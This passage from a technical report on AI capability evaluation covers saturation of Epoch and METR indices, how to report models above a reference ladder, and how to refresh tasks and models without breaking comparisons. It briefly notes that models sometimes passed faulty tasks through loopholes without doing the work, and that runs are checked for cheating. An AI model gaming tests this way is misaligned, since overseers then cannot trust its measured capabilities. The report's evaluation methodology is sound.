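The published intervals are consistent with growing uncertainty above the fixed points. o3 scores 147.1, with a 90% interval that extends 1.7 points below the score and 1.5 above. For Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 154.0, Epoch AI gives an interval that extends 2.5 points below and 4.4 above. Gemini 3 Pro is only four points above GPT-5, so extrapolation can't explain all of the extra width. Newer models often have fewer results, and more of their scores are near the maximum.

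The second cause is becoming more important. GPT-5.2 scored 32% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and the best score is now 100%. As models reach the maximum score on such benchmarks, the top of the index depends on the few benchmarks that still separate them. Epoch AI says scores may shift slightly as it adds results, and it may revisit the fixed points. A fixed point nearer the frontier would reduce the extrapolation.

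### METR's time horizons near the limit of its tasks

METR's time horizons, which are measured in hours, have the same problem. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this works only if the model can solve some of the tasks but not all of them. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, there is little data to show where its curve falls to 50%.

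The intervals then extend further above the estimate than below it. For Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper limit is 4.2 times the estimate, and the estimate is 2.7 times the lower limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

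The estimates also depend more on the choice of statistical model. In a March 2026 note, METR fitted several reasonable curves to Opus 4.6's results. The 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Estimates for most other models varied less. Opus 4.6's estimates were the most sensitive because it was closest to the end of the task set, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

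In one of METR's checks, the researcher changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 instead of rising. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. With more long tasks in the data, that crossing point would have depended less on the easy ones. Leaving out the public tasks also lowered the horizon, to about 7 hours, almost entirely because this removed a few research-engineering tasks that Opus 4.6 did well on.

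Extending the curve to longer tasks also requires assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and found that this isn't true even within the measured range. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nobody can check the assumption for tasks longer than any in the set.

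Trends are more robust than the positions of individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR has responded by adding tasks and warning readers. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which narrowed the upper limits for recent models. But METR's progress report for February (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

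In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities were becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it expects to take people far longer than those in the original set, and open-ended tasks, which are harder to score. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. This is a floor effect, because a count of useful evaluations can't separate models that all score zero. A finer grading scale might separate them if the graders could apply it consistently.

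### Making a task set last longer

If all the tasks in a set are equally hard, a model's score goes from 10% to 90% as its ability rises by 4.4 logits. At the rates described earlier, 33 and 100 points a month on CAISI's scale, frontier models would improve that much in about 23 and 8 months, respectively. ExploitBench lasted about four months from publication, partly because Mythos Preview had already captured more than half the flags.

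A task set stays useful for longer if its difficulties are spread out, but it measures models in the middle of the range somewhat less precisely. The table compares 100 tasks that all have difficulty 0 with 100 tasks spread evenly in difficulty from −3 to 3.

| Model's ability | Standard error, equal difficulty | Standard error, spread difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
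| 4 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

The spread is worth the loss for a ladder that has to serve several generations of models. Evaluators should start building harder tasks once the top reference model scores about 80%, because writing and checking new tasks takes time. By 90%, the task set can still rank weaker models but is a poor test of the strongest.

### Reporting a model beyond the ladder

For a model above the top rung, evaluators should report a minimum lead instead of a point estimate:

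minimum lead = measured lead − 1.645 × standard error

This gives a lower bound with 95% confidence. On the hard set in the first example, the new model leads the top reference model by 0.98 logits with a standard error of 0.23, so the lower bound is 0.6 logits. On the easy set, it leads by 0.95 logits with a standard error of 0.60, so the lower bound is just below zero, and we can't conclude from that set that the new model is more capable.

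The minimum lead of 0.6 applies to this task set. A claim about other task sets must also allow for the two models' quirks. If each model's quirks have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, the standard error rises to 0.48 and the minimum lead falls to 0.2.

| Result | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| Clear lead, and the tasks still separate models | "Above the top reference model by at least 0.6 logits on this task set" |
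| Both models near the maximum | "Level with or above the top reference model; these tasks could not separate them" |
| New model solves every task | "Above the top reference model by at least X; the tasks set no upper limit" |
| New model solves no tasks | "Success rate below 7% on these tasks" (for 41 tasks) |

GPT-6 Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench can illustrate the third case. If that score means it fully exploited all 41 bugs, and it was tested under the same conditions as Mythos Preview, which fully exploited 18, then GPT-6 Astra is at least 2 logits more capable at this kind of attack. This bound allows for noise in both results. It could be too high if the two models had different budgets or numbers of attempts, so a report should give the budget and number of attempts for each.

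Evaluators should not describe such a model as "2.15 of the way" between two reference models. A fraction above 1 looks as precise as one below it, but its uncertainty grows quickly as it rises. If the reference models are one logit apart and every model has a standard error of 0.2, the fraction's standard error is about 0.24 at the midpoint, 0.49 at a fraction of 2 and 0.75 at 3. Evaluators should also avoid "months ahead of the trend", which assumes that the trend continues beyond the data. On a chart, an arrow pointing upwards from the minimum is clearer than a dot with a long error bar.

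### When the threshold is above the ladder

A lower bound on a model's capability can show that the model has crossed a threshold, but not that it remains below one. If the threshold lies somewhere above the top rung, a minimum lead of 0.6 logits over that rung doesn't establish whether the model has reached the threshold.

METR, for example, estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a developer had set a threshold of four hours, the lower limit would show that the model had crossed it. If the threshold were 40 hours, the developer couldn't tell whether the model had crossed it, because the interval includes values on both sides of 40. A developer who relied on the 12-hour estimate alone would probably conclude, wrongly, that the test had ruled out the danger.

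To show that a model is below a threshold, evaluators need an upper bound on its capability, which requires tasks the model fails. These tasks should represent the harm the threshold describes. Kimi K3's zero on full exploits is useful because it suggests a success rate below 7% on similar browser bugs under the same conditions. But it doesn't rule out other kinds of attack. UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, and concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help.

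A high position on a general index also doesn't replace testing against the outside standard that matters. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the ECI, along with four others, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The index alone could not have shown this, and it would be just as unreliable for judging whether a model can carry out a particular attack.

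Until evaluators have harder tasks, a developer should give a model above the ladder at least the safeguards that the top reference model needed. It should also treat the threshold as possibly crossed and run the more expensive tests described earlier, such as bottleneck assessments and threat simulations. These precautions will sometimes delay a model that turns out to be safe. The developer can limit delays by preparing harder tasks before it finishes training the model.

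## Changing the reference set without losing earlier comparisons

A ladder goes out of date quickly, and replacing part of it can break the comparison with earlier results. Evaluators can avoid this by changing either the reference models or the tasks, but not both at once. Whichever stays the same connects the old results with the new ones. If both change together, evaluators can no longer tell whether a higher score means a better model or an easier test.

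### Reasons to refresh

| Trigger | How evaluators notice it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models have passed the top rung | They can report only a minimum lead | Add a stronger model, and harder tasks if scores are near 100% |
| A developer is about to withdraw a reference model | Retirement notice | Run the model on every current and planned task set, then replace it |
| Tasks have leaked | Newer models do better on them than their other results predict | Remove the tasks and keep the models |
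| A rung no longer fits | Its shift between task sets is far from the other models' | Look for a cause, then down-weight or replace the model |
| Tasks are faulty | Models pass without solving them, or the scoring is wrong | Repair or remove the tasks and rerun the reference models |
| A developer redefines a capability threshold | New safety policy | Add a rung on each side of the new threshold |

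A withdrawal is the most urgent of these, because evaluators may be unable to run the model on new tasks afterwards. METR reports that one of its evaluations usually takes at least one to two weeks. It runs each task six times, and the roughly 1,000 runs could finish in a day, but faulty tasks and software often force restarts, and staff then check suspicious runs for cheating. At that speed, Anthropic's 60 days' notice leaves time for four to eight evaluations in a row, while OpenAI's two weeks for some preview models may leave time for only one. On 5 December 2026, Opus 4.5 had 48 days left on Anthropic's own service.

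Leaks are harder to notice. One test is to compare older and newer models of the same overall capability. If the newer ones do better on a particular benchmark, they may have seen its questions in training. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, ran this kind of test on ten benchmarks that connect older and newer models on a single capability scale. Nine had enough data, and six of those behaved differently for models from different years. Zhu describes the pattern as consistent with contamination, although a change in what developers train for could produce a similar pattern.

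### A fixed calendar or triggers

If the ladder changes on fixed dates, every evaluator knows them in advance, and nobody can time a change to flatter a particular model. But changing it once a year would be far too slow at present. The frontier has gained 33 to 100 points a month on CAISI's scale. At that rate, the best models would be 0.6 to 1.7 logits above the top rung after three months and 2.3 to 6.9 logits above it after a year.

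Raschka's comparison of open-weight and closed models shows a similar pace. Claude Fable 5 had scored at least 323 on his chosen index by 9 June 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 at least 337 by 1 September. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The top two models in the example cyber ladder date from April, so at least three stronger generations from one developer have appeared since.

If evaluators rely on triggers alone, they may disagree about whether one has occurred, and some will switch to the new version months before others. Frequent changes to the tasks are also a problem because each one adds link error.

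The models and the tasks can follow different schedules, because adding a model doesn't change earlier results. METR added models to its results page on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026 but changed the task set only once. For late 2026, a reasonable rule is to consider a new top rung every three months and respond immediately to notices that a model will be withdrawn. The tasks should change about once a year, or sooner if they leak or saturate.

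Even a year may be too long to wait before updating tasks. METR's January 2026 task set was nearly saturated by February, but Kinniment and colleagues did not publish the update with harder tasks until November.

### The overlap procedure

1. **Archive the current version.** Store the tasks, software, settings and the result of every attempt under a version number.
2. **Add the new reference models while the old ones still run.** Test them on the old tasks under the old conditions, which places them on the existing scale.
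3. **Run the old reference models on the new tasks.** Start with any model that has a retirement date.
4. **Estimate the conversion** from the models that have taken both versions, using a constant shift if the two versions have the same unit and a straight line if they may not.
5. **Publish both series for a period,** with a label on every number to show which version it belongs to.
6. **Retire the old models and tasks,** but keep their results in the statistical fit.

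Steps 2 and 3 fill in a two-by-two table.

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old reference models | Already available | Show how the conversion works at the lower end |
| New reference models | Show how it works at the upper end | Start the new series |

Designers should run the new models on the old tasks, even though those tasks are about to be retired. Without these runs, the conversion depends entirely on the weaker models, and applying it to frontier models means extrapolating. The old tasks don't have to separate the strongest models well, but some of the new reference models should score below about 90% on them.

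Evaluators should ideally change the evaluation software and token budgets at a different time from the tasks. If all of these must change together, evaluators can run a few models on the old tasks under both the old and new conditions, as METR did when it moved to Inspect.

Evaluators should keep running both series at least until one more frontier model has results in both. They can then convert that model's old score to the new series and compare it with its measured new score, which tests the conversion on a model that wasn't used to estimate it. If the two scores differ by more than the stated uncertainty, evaluators should continue the old series while they look for the reason.

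### METR's January 2026 revision

METR's update of its time horizons from version 1.0 to 1.1 is the best-documented change of this kind. METR changed the task set rather than a ladder of reference models, but it linked the two sets of results through models it tested on both versions.

The set grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 others, leaving 102 unchanged, or 45% of the new set. Most of the removed or updated tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. Of the 53 updates, 26 included a new estimate of how long the task takes a person, which can alter a model's time horizon even if the model performs as before.

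METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had values on the old version, for three reasons:

- Some models were no longer publicly available.
- GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools.
- Some models had been far behind the frontier when they came out, so new values were unlikely to change the estimated trend.

The last reason makes sense for METR, which mainly wanted to measure how fast the frontier is moving. It would be a worse reason for a ladder, because an evaluator who wants to place a weaker open-weight model needs a reference model well below the frontier.

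METR's comparison table has both old and new values for seven models. The last two columns show the new values that linking would have predicted from the old ones, using either Sonnet 3.7 alone or a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the values for all seven models.

| Model | Old, minutes | New, minutes | Change | Predicted from Sonnet 3.7 alone | Predicted from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
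| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 9.1 | 5.1 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% | 60 | 55 |
| Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 92 | 95 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 101 | 106 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 148 | 173 |
| Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 310 | 439 |

Sonnet 3.7's horizon rose by a factor of 60/56. Applying that factor to GPT-4 (1106) gives 9.1 minutes, two and a half times its actual new value of 3.6 minutes, and wrongly implies that its horizon rose when it fell. Someone who had re-run only Sonnet 3.7 would have concluded that the two versions were nearly interchangeable.

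### A scale that stretched as well as shifted

The fitted line is

ln(new) = −1.06 + 1.26 × ln(old)

A slope of 1.26 means that the ratios between models' horizons grew. Two models whose old horizons differed by a factor of 10 differ by a factor of about 18 on the new version. If the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, the slope would be 1. With seven models, the 95% interval for the slope is roughly 1.08 to 1.45.

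The line gives the same value for both versions at about 58 minutes. Models below that point moved down and models above it moved up. Sonnet 3.7, at 56 minutes, is almost exactly at that point, which explains why it is misleading as the only link between the versions.

Most of the evidence for the stretch comes from the two GPT-4 versions. For the other five models, the slope is 1.03 and horizons rose by about 23% on average. GPT-4o is not in METR's table of old and new values, but its horizon also fell. In METR's old software, changing only the tasks reduced it from 9.2 to 6 minutes, left Sonnet 3.7's at 56 and raised o3's from 94 to 116. The three shortest horizons all fell, but they all belong to models in OpenAI's GPT-4 family. Without a model of similar ability from another developer, it is impossible to tell whether the scale changed at the lower end or the drop is specific to this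 family.

The unit also exaggerates GPT-4's fall. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes on METR's tasks, so they suggest that going from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one may be a very small gain in ability. By the same reasoning, a fall from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 may be a small loss. Designers should therefore estimate a conversion in capability scores before translating the results into minutes or months.

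Leaving a model out and predicting it from the rest is a fairer test of the line. A line through the other six models gives 6.4 minutes for GPT-4 (1106), which is better than 9.1 but still well above 3.6.

The same uncertainty affects the models that METR did not re-run. Sonnet 4.5's old value was 122 minutes, which the line through all seven models converts to about 148. The seven models scatter around the line by a typical factor of 1.3, so the 95% interval for Sonnet 4.5 is about 71 to 306 minutes. That is proportionally as wide as METR's original interval of 59 to 252 minutes. A conversion like this is good enough to keep an old model on a chart, but it can't replace a new run if the model matters for a decision.

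### The effect on METR's trend

The revision also made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time for time horizons fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth from about 4.6-fold a year to about 6.9-fold. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89.

The stretch would produce a change of this size. If every logarithm is multiplied by 1.26, so is the rate of growth, and 165 divided by 1.26 is 131. The exact match is partly luck, because the two trends use slightly different sets of models.

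METR points out that the new doubling time is inside the old one's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. This is only limited reassurance because, as METR explains, the interval describes how much the result could change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two versions share most of theirs. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it updated the pool without rigid selection criteria. To avoid this, a designer can set quotas in advance for the number of tasks for each skill and each level of difficulty, then fill the same quotas at every refresh.

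Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time appears not to have changed, at 196 days on both the old version and a combined trend. But the combined trend uses the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 without converting them, and joining two series this way can hide a real change as well as create a false one. If the stretch also applied to those models, their horizons would be shorter on the new version and the doubling time would be closer to 155 days. The line can't establish this, since it has no data below 5 minutes and depends heavily on GPT-4.

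The revision lowered the upper limit of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, a clear benefit. METR judged the new task set better overall and accepted a slight change in what the estimates measure. It kept the old series available beside the new one, but readers can easily confuse the two. One answer on the results page still gives GPT-5's horizon as around 2 hours 17 minutes without naming the version. That corresponds to the old value of 138 minutes; the revised value is 214.

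### Holding old values fixed or refitting everything

After a refresh, the statistician can use fixed-parameter equating, which keeps the published capability scores and task difficulties fixed and estimates only the new ones. The alternative is to fit all the data again.

Suppose three reference models have published scores of 0, 1 and 2 logits, and new results suggest that the middle one should be 1.2. If evaluators keep the published scores, the error affects every new model they place near the middle model. If they refit the scale, the middle model moves to 1.2, and earlier placements that depended on it shift too. A model that was 0.1 logits below a capability threshold could then end up above it without being retested.

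Epoch AI refits the whole Epoch Capabilities Index as new results arrive, keeping only the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 fixed. Epoch AI notes in its FAQ that scores may shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed. This approach works well for an index that tracks general progress, because each new result can improve the estimates for all the models. It also needs no formal changeover. But silent changes are a serious problem for a developer who has based a release decision on a particular score.

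Zhu's price index measures how fast AI prices have fallen for a given level of capability, so it needs a capability scale that covers several generations of models. Zhu first fitted ten benchmarks that have scores from models from before and after July 2024, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else, using 4,605 scores from 782 models in all. This connects the generations through benchmarks rather than models. Fixing the ten benchmarks prevents new ones with few results from distorting the scale, but any fault in the ten affects every other estimate.

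Zhu tested how much such faults could matter by removing the six suspect benchmarks and refitting the scale. The models stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the gaps between them changed. When Zhu took the capability estimates at face value, the estimated annual fall in the price of a given capability shrank from 59% to 32%. Under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, it shrank from 40% to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance. A designer who checks only that the models keep their order after a refresh could miss this kind of error.

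datamager, a pseudonymous blogger, tried fixing the models instead. The blogger rebuilt four versions of a well-known index and held every published model score constant as the benchmarks changed. Earlier scores then moved by exactly zero. The method guarantees that result, however, so it is not evidence that the scores were right.

Old values may also need changing when they are wrong. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less (METR, 2026). Keeping the published values would have made recent progress look faster than it was.

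For a ladder that informs safety decisions, the best compromise is to hold values fixed within a version and refit everything when a new version begins. Each new version should come with a table of every model's old and new scores and the reason for any large change. Evaluators should also check whether the new scores would change any past threshold judgement and, if so, tell the developer directly.

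### Keeping a stable series beside a changing one

AISI keeps its 70-task cyber subset unchanged, so part of its work needs no conversion. Scores on the subset from 2025 and 2026 are directly comparable as long as the conditions stay the same. In mid-2026, AISI still got the same placements for open-weight models from the subset as from the full suite.

A fixed subset becomes less useful over time because frontier models improve and each additional run risks leaking the tasks. The 70-task set has only eight expert-level tasks, so it will stop separating strong models long before its easier tiers stop being useful for comparing weaker ones. It works best for linking results between versions over a year or two.

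Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a stable index and a changing one called the Intelligence Index, which averages scores on nine benchmarks. By version 5.0.1, the company had dropped five of the nine benchmarks in version 4.1.1, including GPQA Diamond and SciCode, and replaced three others with newer editions or subsets. Only AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, kept its name.

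An average score can fall while models improve if the benchmarks change. The index's top score was 69 in August 2025, when GPT-5 was new, and 61 by the time of GPT-5.6, according to datamager. The newer model was more capable, but the benchmarks were harder.

Artificial Analysis describes its Progress Index as a single scale that stays consistent over time, with scores from item response theory so that users can compare models released years apart. Raschka chose it for this reason when he measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The Intelligence Index is better for choosing between this month's models because its current benchmarks are hard enough to separate them.

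Some components of the changing index have reference models of their own. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AA-Briefcase, a test of office work in which judges compare models' outputs in pairs. The company sets GPT-5.5 at 1000 Elo points and freezes each model's rating when it joins the index. It then converts the rating to a score between 0 and 1:

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

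Freezing ratings prevents later models from changing the scores of earlier ones, but two models that joined months apart then have ratings based on different opponents. The formula also caps the score at 1 for any rating above 2500. Artificial Analysis says it may change the reference values as models improve. A ladder's operators should announce such a change as a new version, because it would change every score at once.

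### How link errors accumulate

Suppose each refresh introduces a new version of the task set, and a group of reference models links it to the version before. A comparison between the first version and the latest one then depends on every link in between. If the errors are independent and each link has a standard error of e, their variances add up to ne² after n refreshes, so

accumulated link error = e × √n

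With five reference models, 100 tasks per version and s = 0.3, one link has an error of 0.18 logits. The accumulated error is 0.37 after four refreshes and 0.55 after nine. At the frontier's recent pace of progress, 0.55 logits corresponds to between one and three months. An error of that size is small for a trend over several years but large for judging whether a model is just below a threshold.

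The errors are independent only if each link uses different models. Suppose the same five models take versions A, B and C. The link from A to B is their average logit on B minus their average on A, and the link from B to C is their average on C minus their average on B. Adding the two links cancels the average on B, including the models' quirks on that version, and leaves the direct difference between A and C, with the error of a single link.

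Partial overlap gives part of this benefit. If each link has k models and shares m of them with the next link, then

accumulated link error = e × √(n − (n − 1) × m/k)

| Refreshes | All five models new each time | Four of five kept each time | All five kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Replacing one model at a time therefore nearly halves the accumulated error after nine refreshes, compared with replacing the whole ladder each time. This is a strong reason to use open-weight models for the rungs that should last, and also a reason to stagger retirements. A designer who knows two closed models will become unavailable in the same quarter should add a successor to one of them early.

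Evaluators can also skip the chain by running a few surviving models on both the oldest version and the newest. With three such models, the direct link has an error of 0.24 logits. If the whole ladder changes at each refresh, the chain's error is slightly larger than this after two refreshes and more than twice as large after nine.

Direct links work only while the same models can solve some, but not all, of the tasks in both versions. The frontier can outgrow a set of equally hard tasks in 8 to 23 months, so a model from the start of that period may score close to zero on the next version. Each new task set should therefore include some easier tasks for the long-lived rungs, even though those tasks won't help measure the newest models.

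The square-root rule also assumes that errors are as likely to go up as down. Refreshes could instead push the scale in the same direction every time, for example if designers always keep the tasks on which recent models do well, or replace each retired model with one that refuses slightly less. A bias of 0.05 logits per refresh would add up to 0.45 after nine refreshes, and keeping the same models would not necessarily cancel it. Comparing the chain with a direct link can reveal a drift this large only if the direct link is precise, which may take more than three surviving models.

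Replacing a single rung raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Suppose a designer wants to replace a closed model that is about to be retired with an open-weight one, and measures the gap between them on one set of 100 tasks. The measured gap has a standard error of about 0.41 logits because it includes both models' quirks on that set. Using four independent sets of 100 tasks halves the error to 0.21. The designer should record the gap and give the new model its own position, because treating the two models as equivalent would introduce an error as large as the gap.

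### How other fields replace their standards

The World Health Organization (WHO) faces a similar problem with its reference standards for biological products such as vaccines and hormones, which let laboratories report potency in common units. Each standard is a limited batch. Before it runs out, several laboratories test a candidate replacement side by side with the old batch, and the WHO assigns the new batch a value in the existing unit. A ladder's operators can likewise test a successor model alongside the old one at several institutes before the old one becomes unavailable, and give the successor a measured value on the existing scale instead of starting a new scale.

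PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds' school skills, offers a model for reporting. It changes some of its questions between rounds and publishes a link error for comparisons over time. Analysts combine this with the ordinary standard errors of the two results:

standard error of a change = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + link error²)

Comparisons between countries within one round don't include the link error, because all the countries' results are on the same scale. Similarly, comparisons between models on a ladder need the link error only when the scores come from different versions. Suppose an older model was scored on version 1 and a newer one on version 5, each with a standard error of 0.2 logits, and the newer model leads by 0.7. Without link error, the lead is 2.5 standard errors and looks convincing. Replacing the whole ladder four times adds a link error of 0.37, which reduces the lead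 to 1.5 standard errors. If evaluators publish the link error for every pair of versions, readers can do this calculation themselves.
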